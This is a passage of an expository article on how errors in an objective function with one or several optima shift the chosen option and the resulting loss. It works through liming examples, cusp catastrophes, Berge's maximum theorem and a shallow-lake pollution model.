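# How small errors in an objective with several optima can change the chosen policy abruptly

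## Why does a small error in an objective usually cost little?

Optimisation means choosing the best option according to some measure of how good each option is. A farmer who looks for the most profitable amount of fertiliser is optimising, and so is a learning algorithm that adjusts an AI agent to make its reward as high as possible. The objective is the function the optimiser is told to maximise. People rarely write down an objective that matches exactly what they want, because measurements are imprecise, some effects go uncounted, and some values are hard to express in numbers. The optimiser therefore picks the best option according to a slightly wrong function. How much this matters depends on the shape of the functions as well as the size of the error. If there is a single rounded peak, a small error moves the choice only slightly, and the chosen option is almost as good as the best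 one. If there are several peaks of almost the same height, the same error can move the choice to a completely different option, which is sometimes significantly worse and sometimes almost as good.

### Liming a field

Farmers in Western Australia spread lime on acidic soil to help their crops. Each extra tonne helps less than the one before but still costs money, so profit peaks at some rate. *Thinking like an economist 24* (2006), an article by the agricultural economist David Pannell on his blog Pannell Discussions, gives figures for one case. The most profitable rate is 2.7 tonnes per hectare, but any rate from 1.8 to 4.3 tonnes earns at least 95% of the maximum profit. A farmer can therefore apply a third too little lime, or more than half too much, and lose at most 5% of that maximum.

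True welfare is the function that measures what people actually want from the choice. In the lime example, it is the money the field really makes at each rate. The objective is the profit curve on the adviser's graph. The misspecification is the difference between the two, and there is certainly some, since Pannell admits that measurement error, sampling error and "sheer guesswork" all go into such a graph. The loss is the highest true welfare available minus the true welfare of the choice made. How much is lost is a separate question from how far the choice moves, and the lime figures show that the rate can move a long way with only a small loss.

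A peak, or local maximum, is an option better than all nearby options, and the global maximum is the best option of all. A function is concave if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes above the graph, so the graph is a dome with no valleys.

A dome is nearly flat at the top. Johannes Kepler observed this in 1615 about the volume of wine barrels, as Cardil recounts in *Kepler*. Kepler treated the barrel as a cylinder and held fixed the diagonal from the middle of one side to the far rim. For a diagonal d and a height h, the volume is (π/4)d²h − (π/16)h³, which is largest when h = 2d/√3. With the same diagonal, a barrel that is 10% too tall holds about 1.5% less than the best one, and a barrel that is 20% too tall holds 6.4% less, so doubling the error in height roughly quadruples the lost volume.

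At a smooth maximum away from the edges of the range, the slope must be zero, because otherwise a small step uphill would increase the objective. A small move away from the maximum therefore lowers the objective only through curvature, and this effect grows with the square of the distance.

### The second-order loss

Kepler's observation concerns a mistake in the choice. The step from there to a mistake in the objective takes a little more work. Write W(x) for true welfare at option x, J(x) for the objective, and e(x) = J(x) − W(x) for the misspecification. Let x* be the truly best choice and y the choice that maximises J. Three conditions come in:

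- W is strongly concave with curvature at least m. On a single dimension this means that the slope of W falls by at least m for every unit moved to the right, so the dome is at least as sharply rounded as the parabola −(m/2)x².
- The best choice is interior, that is, not at the edge of the available range.
- The slope of e is nowhere steeper than ε.

Since the choice y is an interior maximum of J, the slope of J at y is zero. J is W plus e, so the slopes of W and e must cancel at y. The slope of true welfare, W, is therefore at most ε there.

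Now compare y with x*, where the slope of W is zero. Between the two points the slope changes by at most ε in total, and it changes by at least m per unit of distance. The distance therefore cannot exceed ε/m:

|y − x*| ≤ ε/m.

For the loss, imagine walking from y back up to x*. The height gained is the slope added up along the way. The slope starts at no more than ε and shrinks by at least m with each unit walked, so its graph fits inside a triangle with height ε and base ε/m. The area of that triangle is half the height times the base:

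W(x*) − W(y) ≤ ε²/(2m).

A small error in the objective moves the choice only slightly, and welfare is nearly flat over that distance. Both the distance and the slope shrink in proportion to the error, so the loss is proportional to the square of the error. Economists call this a second-order loss.

Both bounds hold for any number of variables. The lecture notes *Gradient Descent* prove the inequality behind the first, and Davenport and Romberg prove the second in *Convergence of gradient descent*. (Both sources state their results for minimisation, so the dome becomes a bowl.) Davenport and Romberg use the second bound as a stopping rule, because a search that halts once the slope is at most ε is within ε²/(2m) of the best value. An optimiser with a slightly wrong objective is in the same position as one that has the right objective but stops a little early.

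Their notes also give a lower limit on the loss. If the curvature of W never exceeds M and there is room to move, a single well-chosen step from y improves welfare by at least the square of the slope at y divided by 2M. The loss therefore scales with the square of the slope.

Suppose that a field's true profit in dollars per hectare is 200 − 10(x − 2.7)², where x is tonnes of lime. The curvature m is then 20. The farmer's only mistake is to underestimate the price of lime by $20 a tonne. The objective is therefore too high by 20x, and the slope of the misspecification is 20 everywhere.

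| Error in the price per tonne | Rate chosen | Distance moved | Loss per hectare |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 3.7 tonnes | 1 tonne | $10 |
| $2 | 2.8 tonnes | 0.1 tonnes | $0.10 |
| $0.20 | 2.71 tonnes | 0.01 tonnes | $0.001 |

If the error is a tenth the size, the choice moves a tenth as far and the lost profit is a hundredth as large. Both bounds hold with equality here because the profit curve is a parabola and the error is a straight line.

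A flatter peak means that a move of a fixed length costs less, but it also lets a given error in the objective move the choice further. The second effect is stronger, so the same error causes a larger loss. Halving the curvature of the invented field to 10 makes the $20 mistake shift the rate by 2 tonnes instead of 1 and raises the loss from $10 to $20. Both bounds have m in the denominator. *Flat Earth Economics* (Pannell, 2006) emphasises the first effect, noting that decision makers often have a wide margin for error and can use it to pursue aims that the calculation left out. That is sound advice for someone who knows roughly where the best rate lies, but it is less reassuring when the optimiser picks the rate from a flawed curve.

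Quadratic growth can also sound alarming. *POTs* (Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues, 2018) considers a service provider that maximises its own utility together with its model of social benefit, which differs from the real social benefit. The paper assumes that the functions are strictly concave and that the provider's choice nearly maximises its model. It then shifts a little weight from the model to the real function and approximates how fast real benefit improves. The rate is at least proportional to the square of the slope of real benefit at the provider's choice. The model is nearly level there, so this slope is essentially the slope of the misspecification, the same ε as above. The paper concludes that the harm grows "quadratically fast" as the model diverges from reality. This describes the same curve at larger errors. In the invented field, a $2 mistake costs ten cents, but a $40 mistake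 costs $40, a fifth of the whole profit.

Economists call the general principle the envelope theorem. It describes how the highest attainable value of an objective changes with a parameter such as a price. The rate of change is the same as if the choice stayed fixed, because adjusting the choice adds nothing to first order, meaning nothing in proportion to the change in the parameter. In the earlier example, the $20 mistake inflates the apparent profit at the old rate of 2.7 tonnes by $54, from $200 to $254. Moving to 3.7 tonnes adds only another $10. The farmer therefore expects $264 but receives $190, when staying at 2.7 tonnes would have earned $200. The profit is $74 less than the farmer expected, but the mistake costs only $10, so a large gap between expected and actual profit is poor evidence of a bad choice.

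Traditional versions of the envelope theorem assume that the set of options has a convenient structure, such as a continuous range. *Envelope Theorems for Arbitrary Choice Sets* (Milgrom and Segal, 2002) showed that the formula holds for any set of options, wherever the best attainable value has a well-defined rate of change. The best attainable value can therefore vary smoothly even where the best choice does not.

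### Small private losses, larger social ones

The economists George Akerlof and Janet Yellen built a theory of recessions on this flatness. In *A Near-Rational Model of the Business Cycle, with Wage and Price Inertia* (1985), some firms keep their wages and prices unchanged after a change in the money supply, although a perfect optimiser would adjust them. Akerlof and Yellen call this behaviour near-rational because the firm's loss is second-order in the size of the shock, but the effect on total output and employment is first-order.

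Rough arithmetic shows how a pricing error that barely reduces a firm's profit can have a larger effect on the economy. Suppose that after a shock every firm's best price is 1% higher, but a quarter of firms leave their prices unchanged. Each of those firms is still near the top of its profit curve, so it loses profit on the order of 0.01 squared, or one part in ten thousand, multiplied by a constant. The average price is about a quarter of a per cent too low, even before other firms react. That shortfall and its effects on spending and jobs are proportional to the shock. If the shock were ten times smaller, each firm's loss would be a hundred times smaller, but the error in the average price would be only ten times smaller.

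The result does not depend on the market that Akerlof and Yellen modelled. *Demand Disturbances and Aggregate Fluctuations* starts from a fully classical competitive economy, where a rise in demand changes prices but not output. If some firms follow the near-rational habit of hiring and producing more when demand rises, changes in demand also change total output.

None of this contradicts the derivation. A function is flat at its own maximum, but a different function need not be flat there. The firms are near their maximum profit, where employment may still have a steep slope. The same can happen with nitrogen fertiliser. According to Pannell Discussions' *The economics of nitrogen in agriculture*, a wide range of rates is almost as profitable as the best one in most cases, so a moderate cut below the farmer's optimum costs the farmer little. Yet nitrogen pollutes rivers and coastal waters,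 and if each kilogram does about the same damage, the damage falls in proportion to the cut. If true welfare includes this damage but the objective is profit alone, the error in the objective has a slope equal to the damage per kilogram. The formula still applies, but ε may not be small.

### What the result assumes

For the bound to be small, the error must have a small slope, whatever its height. An objective that is $1,000 too high for every option has an error with zero slope, and it leads to the right choice. But a ripple in the profit curve only ten cents high can be very steep. If it rises those ten cents within a single kilogram of lime, its slope is about $100 a tonne, and the bound permits a loss of $250 on a field that earns $200. The ripple's small height also limits the loss, but for a different reason and at a first-order rate.

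If a peak is too flat, the loss doesn't shrink with the square of the error. For example, W(x) = −x⁴ has zero curvature at its peak, so no positive m exists. An error with slope 0.004 moves the choice by 0.1 and causes a loss of 0.0001. An error a thousand times smaller still moves the choice by 0.01, and the loss becomes ten thousand times smaller, whereas under the square it would become a million times smaller. Small errors still cause little loss at such a peak, but they move the choice relatively far.

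The requirement that the best choice be interior is the easiest to relax. If the farmer can afford only 2 tonnes per hectare, profit in the invented field is still rising by $14 a tonne at that limit, so the farmer buys 2 tonnes even after a $2 mistake about the price. Both bounds still hold in such cases if the options form an unbroken range (in several dimensions, a convex set), though the proof is slightly longer. A mistake about the limit itself can reduce profit. Stopping at 1.9 tonnes when the farmer could afford 2 costs $1.50, and stopping at 1.99 costs 14 cents, so making the error ten times smaller makes the loss only about ten times smaller.

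The remaining condition is that true welfare W has a single peak. The objective J can have several, since a wavy misspecification can add peaks, but they all lie within ε/m of x* as long as the misspecification's slope stays below ε. W needs a single peak because the derivation inferred that y is close to x* from the small slope of W at y, which is valid only if W levels off in one place. Suppose the farmer could instead leave the soil acid and sow a crop that tolerates it, for almost the same profit. W would then have a second peak, far from the first, where its slope is also zero.

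## How can a small error move the best choice a long way?

Suppose the acid-tolerant crop earns $199 a hectare with no lime, and the ordinary crop earns $200 at its best rate of 2.7 tonnes, so the farmer should grow the ordinary crop and lime. If the farmer overestimates the price of lime by $2 a tonne, the ordinary crop's apparent profit falls by $5.30 a hectare, while the acid-tolerant crop's stays the same. The acid-tolerant crop then looks $4.30 better, so the farmer grows it and buys no lime. The error moves the rate by 2.7 tonnes, compared with a tenth of a tonne when there was only one crop to choose from, although it costs the farmer only $1 a hectare.

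If the farmer overestimates the price by 37 cents, liming at about 2.68 tonnes still looks best, but at 38 cents using no lime looks best. A switch point lies between these two errors. It is a setting of the objective at which two peaks are exactly equal, so that the best choice changes from one to the other. The best amount of lime drops from about 2.68 tonnes to zero at a single price, not gradually over the last cent. A jump is a large change in the best choice caused by an arbitrarily small change in the objective.

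### A curve with two peaks

The farmer's two crops are separate options, but a single smooth curve can behave in the same way. The standard example is a family of curves with two adjustable settings, a and b:

U(x) = −x⁴/4 + ax²/2 + bx.

Here x is the choice. When a is positive, the curve has two humps, because the middle term raises it on both sides of zero and the fourth-power term lowers it farther out. The last term tilts the curve, raising the right side if b is positive and the left side if b is negative.

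The peaks and valleys of U lie where its slope, −x³ + ax + b, is zero, so ax − x³ equals −b there. If a is zero or negative, ax − x³ only falls as x increases, so it equals −b only once and U has a single peak. If a is positive, ax − x³ falls to −2(a/3)^(3/2) at x = −√(a/3), climbs to 2(a/3)^(3/2) at x = √(a/3), and then falls again, so it takes every value between those two limits three times. U therefore has two peaks with a valley between them exactly when |b| is less than 2(a/3)^(3/2). Squaring both sides gives the usual form of the condition, 4a³ > 27b².

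When b is zero and a is positive, the peaks stand at −√a and √a and both have height a²/4. A small tilt raises the right peak by b√a and lowers the left one by the same amount, so the gap in height between the best peak and its nearest rival is about 2|b|√a. Each peak shifts sideways by only about b/(2a), the slope of the added term divided by the curvature at the peak, as the single-peak analysis predicts. But as b passes from slightly negative to slightly positive, the right peak becomes the higher one, and the best choice jumps a distance of 2√a.

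The table below gives the numbers for a = 1. The last column tracks a hill-climber, a method that takes only small uphill steps. It starts on the left peak.

| b | Left peak (height) | Right peak (height) | Best choice overall | Hill-climber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | −1.05 (0.352) | 0.95 (0.153) | −1.05 | −1.05 |
| −0.01 | −1.005 (0.260) | 0.995 (0.240) | −1.005 | −1.005 |
| 0 | −1 (0.250) | 1 (0.250) | −1 or 1 | −1 |
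| 0.01 | −0.995 (0.240) | 1.005 (0.260) | 1.005 | −0.995 |
| 0.3 | −0.79 (−0.022) | 1.13 (0.570) | 1.13 | −0.79 |
| 0.4 | none | 1.16 (0.684) | 1.16 | 1.16 |

Suppose true welfare is the curve with b = −0.01 and the objective is the curve with b = 0.01. The misspecification is then 0.02x, a line with slope 0.02. The curvature at the best peak is about 2, so if that were the only peak, the choice would move by about 0.02/2 = 0.01. Instead it moves by 2.01, about two hundred times as far, and true welfare falls by about 0.02.

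Physicists use the same family upside down, because physical systems settle where energy is lowest. Jain and Bhagwat (2023), in *Catastrophe theoretic approach to the Higgs Mechanism*, study the energy x⁴ + ax² + bx, which is U multiplied by −4 with the settings relabelled. They keep their a negative, which gives two valleys. As b rises through zero, the lowest point jumps from the right valley to the left one.

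### The switch point and the fold

The hill-climber in the table stays on the left peak when b rises above 0, even though the right peak is now higher, because it would have to go downhill to cross the valley between them. It is still on the left peak at b = 0.01, 0.1 and 0.3. It moves only when that peak disappears, at b = 2/(3√3), or about 0.385. There the left peak and the valley meet at x = −0.577, and the curve rises from that point all the way to the right peak at x = 1.155. If b then falls again, the climber stays on the right peak until b reaches −0.385. Between these two values of b, the climber's position depends on where it has been, a property called hysteresis.

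Catastrophe theory, which René Thom developed in the 1960s, has separate names for the two events. It studies how the peaks and valleys of a smooth function appear, merge and vanish as its settings change. In a fold, a peak and a valley meet and disappear. e-MATH's *The Catastrophe Machine* gives the simplest case, y = x³ + ax, which has a local minimum when a is negative and none when a is positive. The Maxwell set consists of the settings at which two peaks tie (or two valleys, when minimising). The switch points are the settings in this set where the tied peaks are the highest. For the family U, the Maxwell set is the half-line where b is zero and a is positive, and folds occur along the two curves b = ±2(a/3)^(3/2).

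On a map with a and b as its axes, the two fold curves meet at a sharp point, called the cusp, at a = b = 0. The half-line of ties also ends there. At the cusp, U is −x⁴/4, which has the kind of peak without curvature described earlier, so a small tilt moves the best choice relatively far, but the movement is continuous. Just beyond the cusp the jumps are small, because their size is 2√a. The best choice jumps by 0.2 when a = 0.01 and by 2 when a = 1.

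A system with several optima can jump either when its current optimum disappears or when another becomes better, depending on which rule it follows. In the American Mathematical Society's account of the cusp, the system stays in its local minimum until it reaches a fold, then jumps. Fernández and Fort (2009), in *Catastrophic Phase Transitions and Early Warnings in a Spatial Ecological Model*, describe both rules. Under the delay convention, a system remains in its equilibrium until that equilibrium disappears. Under the Maxwell convention, it always moves to the global optimum. They treat the two conventions as ends of a continuum, because large enough disturbances can knock a system out of an inferior equilibrium before it disappears.

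Their grazing model shows how far apart the two events can be. Vegetation grows towards a maximum density while animals eat it, and the stable amounts of vegetation are the minima of a potential, a function analogous to energy. When the maximum density is 7.5 in the model's units, the lush and sparse states have equal potential at a grazing rate of about 1.91. The lush state then holds roughly six times as much vegetation as the sparse one. By their formulas, however, the lush state persists until the rate reaches about 2.02, and a collapsed pasture recovers only when the rate falls to about 1.71.

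The two events also differ near the current choice. As a climber approaches a fold, the curvature at its peak shrinks towards zero, and each further change in b moves it by a larger amount. When it leaves the peak, its score jumps, from −0.083 to 0.667 with a = 1. At a switch point the score does not jump, because the two peaks are equally high, and both still have a curvature of 2. Measurements of slope and curvature around the current choice therefore cannot show that the other peak is about to become higher.

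Folds rarely affect a global optimiser, because the peak that vanishes is usually not the highest. When the left peak vanishes at b = 0.385, it is 0.75 lower than the right one. Bogaevsky notes in *Perestroikas of Shocks and Singularities of Minimum Functions* that at an ordinary point of a fold curve, the minimum about to vanish is not the lowest one. A climber stays on its peak until that peak vanishes at a fold, even though a global optimiser would have switched when the two peaks tied. Methods that train an AI agent by many small adjustments are more like the climber, so conclusions about the best policy do not automatically apply to the trained one.

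### The best value changes continuously

Although the best choice jumps at b = 0, the height of the best peak does not. In the table it falls from 0.260 to 0.250 and rises to 0.260 again. The French mathematician Claude Berge proved the general result, known as the maximum theorem, in 1959. Let θ stand for all the settings of the objective, let X(θ) be the set of available options, and write

V(θ) = max { J(x, θ) : x in X(θ) },

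X*(θ) = { x in X(θ) : J(x, θ) = V(θ) }.

V is the best attainable value, and X* is the set of best choices, which may have more than one member. The theorem applies when J is continuous in x and θ together, and X(θ) is never empty, is compact (for ordinary numerical choices, bounded and including its own edges), and changes continuously with θ. V is then continuous, and X* is non-empty, compact and upper hemicontinuous.

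Upper hemicontinuity is a one-sided kind of continuity. If a sequence of settings approaches θ, and best choices for those settings approach some option x, then x must be a best choice at θ. In the family with a = 1, the best choices approach 1 as b falls to 0 from above and −1 as b rises to 0 from below, so both 1 and −1 must be best at b = 0. But a best choice at θ need not be close to any best choice at nearby settings. The option −1 is best at b = 0, yet for every positive b, however small, no best choice lies anywhere near it. As the settings move away from a tie, the set of best choices can suddenly lose members, but it cannot suddenly gain one far from all the old ones.

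When the set of options stays the same, there is a short proof that V is continuous. If a change in the settings alters the value of every option by at most δ, then the old best choice is still worth at least V − δ, and no option is now worth more than V + δ. The best value has therefore moved by at most δ, whether or not the best choice has moved. If there is only one best choice at every setting, upper hemicontinuity is the same as ordinary continuity, so the theorem also implies that the choice cannot jump. A strictly concave objective on a convex set of options guarantees a single best choice.

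V is continuous at a tie, but it isn't smooth. John Danskin's theorem, from a 1967 book on max-min problems, gives its slope. Suppose that the set of options is fixed and compact, and that J has a continuous rate of change in θ. If the settings move in a direction d, then V changes at the rate

V′(θ; d) = max { ∇J(x, θ) · d : x in X*(θ) },

where ∇J is the slope of J with respect to the settings while x stays fixed. In words, one takes every option that is currently best, works out how quickly its value would rise, and keeps the highest figure. If only one option is best, this is the envelope theorem again. If several are best, different options can give the highest figure in different directions.

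For the family U, an increase in b raises the value of option x at the rate x. At b = 0 the best options are −√a and √a. As b increases, √a gains fastest, at the rate √a. As b decreases, −√a gains fastest, also at the rate √a. The best value therefore rises in both directions from the tie, and close to it

V(b) ≈ a²/4 + √a |b|.

The graph has a V-shaped kink at b = 0, where its slope changes from −√a to √a. This change of 2√a equals the length of the jump. The farmer's graph also has a kink. As the supposed price of lime rises, the best apparent profit falls by $2.68 for every extra dollar per tonne, because the plan uses 2.68 tonnes. When the error reaches 37 cents, the line becomes level because the new plan uses no lime.

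Jain and Bhagwat derive the same kink for the lowest energy, and physicists call this a first-order phase transition. At the kink the best value has no single rate of change, so the envelope formula does not apply there. Someone who tracks only the best attainable score as the objective changes will see no jump in it, even when an entirely different solution has replaced the old one.

### Exact ties and near-ties

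In a single problem, an exact tie is a coincidence. The family U has a tie only when b is exactly zero, which has probability zero if b is drawn from any smooth distribution. Jumps still matter because people rarely face one fixed objective. Prices drift, designers adjust weights, and estimates improve as data come in. Each of these changes traces a path through a family of problems, and that path can cross a tie even though a randomly chosen problem would almost never land on one.

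Suppose that both peaks exist all along a path, with the left peak higher at the start and the right peak higher at the end. The difference between their heights changes continuously from positive to negative, so the peaks must be equally high at some point. If no other peak is higher at that point, the best choice jumps between them. For example, as b rises from −0.5 to 0.5 with a fixed at 1, the best choice moves from −1.19 to −1, jumps to 1 when the peaks tie, and then moves to 1.19.

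Some paths between the same start and end points avoid the jump. One could lower a from 1 to −1, raise b from −0.5 to 0.5, and then return a to 1. This route goes around the cusp, through settings where the curve has only one peak, so the best choice moves continuously from −1.19 to 1.19. Whether a jump occurs can therefore depend on the route as well as on how different the two objectives are.

Making the curve asymmetric moves the tie at b = 0 rather than removing it. For example, with a = 1, adding 0.01x³ to U raises the right peak by about 0.01 and lowers the left one by the same amount. A tilt of about −0.01 cancels the difference, so the tie is now near b = −0.01.

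Bogaevsky classifies minimum functions, which give the lowest value of a function for each choice of its parameters. In a typical family with two parameters, the ties for lowest value form curves. Three-way ties occur at isolated points where these curves meet, and a curve can end at a cusp. Small changes to the family shift this pattern but do not remove it. The classification comes from a model of moving matter that cosmologists have used to study the large-scale structure of the universe. In this model, matter piles up where two minima tie.

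Ties can also arise by design. Azevedo and Wolff (2025), in *Broad Validity of the First-Order Approach in Moral Hazard*, compute the contracts that a profit-seeking employer should offer when it can see a worker's output but not the worker's effort. In one example, the worker would accept very poor terms, and the best contract pays nothing unless output is quite high. The worker's expected utility then has two peaks, one at the intended effort and one close to no effort, and the worker is exactly indifferent between them. The tie arises because the employer cuts its spending on incentives until any further cut would make the worker prefer almost no effort. When the worker could earn a positive wage elsewhere, the intended effort is clearly better for the worker in every case they plot. Random draws can therefore be a poor guide to how often ties occur when someone is optimising the incentives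 themselves.

For a misspecified objective, though, an exact tie is more than a jump requires. It is enough that true welfare and the objective lie on opposite sides of one. Call the best peak of true welfare p and its rival q. Leaving aside the small shifts in the peaks themselves, the objective favours q if

e(q) − e(p) > W(p) − W(q),

where e is the misspecification and W is true welfare, as before. The right-hand side is the gap. In the earlier example, with b = −0.01 for true welfare and 0.01 for the objective, the gap is 0.02 and the misspecification favours the right peak by 0.04, so the choice jumps.

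Often only an error's maximum size is known. The uniform error, δ, is the largest misspecification, in either direction, over all available options. It can raise q by at most δ and lower p by at most δ, so it can change their difference by at most 2δ. If 2δ is smaller than the gap, the optimiser stays on the hill around p. Any option no better than q has a value of at most W(q) + δ under the misspecified objective, which is less than p's minimum of W(p) − δ. The optimiser therefore chooses an option truly better than q, and all such options lie on the hill around p because q is the highest peak on any other hill. If 2δ is larger than the gap, some error of that size will move the choice to q, though many others will not.

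Whether an error is small enough to be harmless therefore depends on the gap in height between the best peaks. A uniform error of 0.01 is harmless when the gap is 0.5 but can overturn the choice when the gap is 0.015. An ordinary error is large enough to move the choice a long way when there is a near-tie, meaning that two or more peaks are far apart but almost equally high.

### What survives of catastrophe theory

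Catastrophe theory has a mixed reputation, which it partly deserves. The mathematician Christopher Zeeman popularized it in 1976 with *Catastrophe Theory*, a *Scientific American* article that offered seven "elementary catastrophes" as a way to describe sudden changes. Zeeman and others applied the theory to subjects as varied as stock-market crashes and wars. Rosser (2003), in *The Rise and Fall of Catastrophe Theory Applications in Economics*, describes a model of unrest at Gartree Prison in 1972 in which Zeeman measured "tension" by adding together sickness, applications to the governor and welfare visits. Zeeman then fitted a cusp to the scattered data. Rosser thinks the backlash against the theory went too far, but accepts most of the criticism of this study.

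Sussmann and Zahler (1978), in *A critique of applied catastrophe theory in the behavioral sciences*, argued that catastrophe models only restated that discontinuities exist, that their hypotheses were ambiguous or far-fetched, and that simpler mathematical tools would do better. Another objection, which Rosser considers serious for economics, is that the theory needs a potential function, and nobody can identify one for many social systems. Thom conceded in 1983 that complaints about the models' practical inadequacy were essentially well founded.

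The mathematics was never in doubt. The mathematician Ian Stewart called the elementary theory a completed piece of mathematics in his overview for *Catastrophe Theory* (Johnson and Lacher, 1983), a report to the US Navy with the same title as Zeeman's article. He contrasted physicists, who deduce catastrophes from equations they already have, with social scientists, who usually hypothesise a catastrophe because something seems to change abruptly.

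An optimiser with a stated objective belongs with the physicists' cases, because its potential function is the objective itself, which someone has written down, and the rule that picks the highest peak is part of the problem's definition. Sussmann and Zahler's remark about simpler tools also applies here, since the results above need only continuity and a comparison of heights. Thom's classification adds names and a map, which is reliable close to a cusp, where two peaks have only just separated. Peaks that are far apart need not resemble the polynomial at all, and measurement is needed to tell whether a particular objective has such peaks.

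## How much true value is lost when the choice jumps?

An optimiser with a wrong objective jumps only to an option that scores at least as well on that objective as the truly best option does. If the objective is nearly right, such an option can't be very bad. In the earlier notation, with δ for the uniform error, x* for the truly best choice and y for the choice that maximises the objective J,

W(x*) ≤ J(x*) + δ,

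J(x*) ≤ J(y),

J(y) ≤ W(y) + δ.

The first and third lines hold because the error is at most δ, and the second because y maximises J. Chaining them together gives

W(x*) − W(y) ≤ 2δ.

(Many papers write ε for the uniform error, so the limit appears there as 2ε.)

The proof doesn't require the objective to be smooth or concave, or to have a particular number of peaks, and it holds even when the options are a short list. *Retain or Consolidate?* (Kang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies an AI agent that can either keep its stored notes as they are or have a language model merge, summarise or rewrite them. A small program estimates how likely each of these four actions is to lead to a correct answer and, in its simplest form, picks the action with the highest estimate. If every estimate were within 5 percentage points of the true probability, the chosen action's probability of leading to a correct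 answer would be at most 10 points below that of the best action.

The bound limits the loss, but it does not by itself limit the distance between y and x*. If W has a single peak with curvature at least m, a loss of at most 2δ keeps y within 2√(δ/m) of x*. But if W has a near-tie, y can lie on any hill whose peak is within 2δ of the maximum of W, however far that hill is from x*.

As in the earlier comparison of two peaks, only the difference between the errors at the two options matters, so the bound has a more precise version. Since J(y) is at least J(x*), and J is W plus the misspecification e,

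W(x*) − W(y) ≤ e(y) − e(x*).

In *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025), a clinician should choose treatment A if a patient's risk of some event is below a threshold and treatment B if it is above. The loss from a wrong choice equals the distance between the true risk and the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 20%, the true risk is 23% and the clinician's estimate is 18%. The clinician wrongly chooses A, and the loss is 0.03 on a scale where the best outcome has value 1, which is less than the estimate's error of 0.05. An error can reverse the decision only if the estimate and the true risk are on opposite sides of the threshold, so the loss is never larger than the error. *When Does a Skill Add Value?* (2026) proves the same result for AI agents that decide whether to use an optional skill on a task.

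### One peak and two peaks compared

The version with e(y) − e(x*) also explains why a jump changes the rate at which the loss shrinks. If the slope of the misspecification is never steeper than ε, the difference e(y) − e(x*) is at most ε times the distance between the two choices:

W(x*) − W(y) ≤ ε |y − x*|.

With a single peak, the distance is at most ε/m, so the loss is at most ε²/m. This is twice the sharper limit derived earlier, but still second-order in ε. With two peaks, the distance stays about the same however small ε becomes, so the loss can be first-order, or proportional to ε.

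For small b, the polynomial U(x) = −x⁴/4 + ax²/2 + bx has two peaks when a = 1 and one when a = −1, so the same error can be applied to both shapes. In the first row below, b is 0.01 in true welfare and −0.01 in the objective. Both values are divided by 10 in the second row and by 100 in the third.

| True b | Specified b | Distance moved, two peaks | Loss, two peaks | Distance moved, one peak | Loss, one peak |
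|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.01 | 2.01 | 0.0201 | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| 0.001 | −0.001 | 2.001 | 0.0020 | 0.002 | 0.000002 |
| 0.0001 | −0.0001 | 2.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 0.00000002 |

The second peak makes the loss a hundred times larger in the first row and ten thousand times larger in the last, although both losses there are tiny. Reducing the error to a tenth of its size reduces the loss to a tenth with two peaks, but to a hundredth with one.

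In the table, the true problem changes along with the error, so the two peaks stay close enough for the error to reverse their order. If true welfare instead stays at b = 0.01 and only the objective improves, the loss is about 0.02 for every slightly negative specified b. It drops to about 0.00002 as the specified b rises through zero and the choice returns to the right-hand peak, and it is about 0.000001 at a specified b of 0.008. For any single problem with a clear best peak, the loss is second-order once the error is too small to cross the switch point, whereas the first-order rate describes the worst problem for each size of error.

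The sudden drop from 0.02 to 0.00002 is consistent with the maximum theorem, which concerns the best attainable value of the objective, not the true welfare of the option chosen. That welfare can jump by as much as the gap between the peaks.

People sometimes describe the result of a jump as "a loss of order one", which can mean either a first-order loss, proportional to the error, or a constant loss, written O(1), which doesn't shrink as the error shrinks. Making the objective ten times more accurate cuts a first-order loss to about a tenth but doesn't reduce a constant loss. If the stated measure is the uniform error, the 2δ bound rules out a constant loss, with or without a jump.

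### A lake with two optima

In a well-known economic model of pollution in shallow lakes (up to about three metres deep), two very different policies can be almost equally good. Rain washes phosphorus from fertilised fields into the lake, where it feeds algae. The algae block the light, and the large water plants die. Fish then eat the tiny animals that hid among the plants and fed on the algae, so the algae spread further. A lake can therefore change quite abruptly from clean to murky.

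Wagener (2013), in *Shallow lake economics run deep*, reviews the model, which reduces all this to one equation for the phosphorus concentration s:

ds/dt = a − bs + s²/(1 + s²).

The loading a is the phosphorus that farming adds, bs is the amount that settles into the sediment, and the last term stands for the feedback through algae, plants and fish. A planner picks one loading for all time and waits until the lake settles down. The concentration then stays constant, so a = bs − s²/(1 + s²). Welfare is

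W = log a − cs²,

where log a (a natural logarithm) is the benefit to farmers and cs² is the harm to tourists and fishermen. The weight c says how important the lake is compared with farming, and it is the kind of number that a planner can easily get slightly wrong.

*The Economics of Shallow Lakes* (Mäler, Xepapadeas and de Zeeuw, 2000) sets b at 0.6. At a loading of 0.1, a lake can then be clean (s = 0.33) or turbid (s = 1), depending on its history. A clean lake becomes turbid when the loading exceeds 0.1021, and a turbid one recovers only when the loading falls to 0.0898.

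To find the peaks of welfare, write g(s) for the loading that keeps the lake at s, so g(s) = 0.6s − s²/(1 + s²). Its slope is g′(s) = 0.6 − 2s/(1 + s²)². Welfare is log g(s) − cs², and its slope is zero when g′(s)/g(s) = 2cs. Rearranging gives the weight for which a given state can be a peak:

c = g′(s) / (2s g(s)).

The formula gives c = 0.366 at s = 0.37 and c = 0.365 at s = 1.77. When c is close to these values, welfare therefore has a clean peak at a loading of about 0.102 and a turbid peak at about 0.304. The switch point is at c ≈ 0.3658, where both peaks have a height of −2.337. The clean lake is better when c is above this value, and the turbid lake is better when c is below it. Mäler and colleagues put the change at about 0.36, and Wagener traces the whole curve of switch points as b varies.

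The table shows what happens when the planner uses a slightly wrong weight. The figures follow from the formulas above with b = 0.6.

| True c | Assumed c | Best loading | Loading chosen | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.370 | 0.360 | 0.102 | 0.308 | 0.0128 |
| 0.3663 | 0.3653 | 0.102 | 0.304 | 0.0014 |
| 0.380 | 0.370 | 0.102 | 0.102 | 0.000003 |
| 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.308 | 0.317 | 0.0004 |
| 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.0997 | 0.0997 | 0.000002 |
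| 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.0997 | 0.1012 | 0.006 |

In the first row, the planner underestimates the weight by less than 3%, chooses three times the right loading, and ends up with almost five times as much phosphorus in the lake. The loss is about 0.013, of which 0.0124 is the difference in height between the two peaks and 0.0004 is because the planner slightly misses the top of the turbid peak. The planner calculates that the turbid lake is better by about 0.018.

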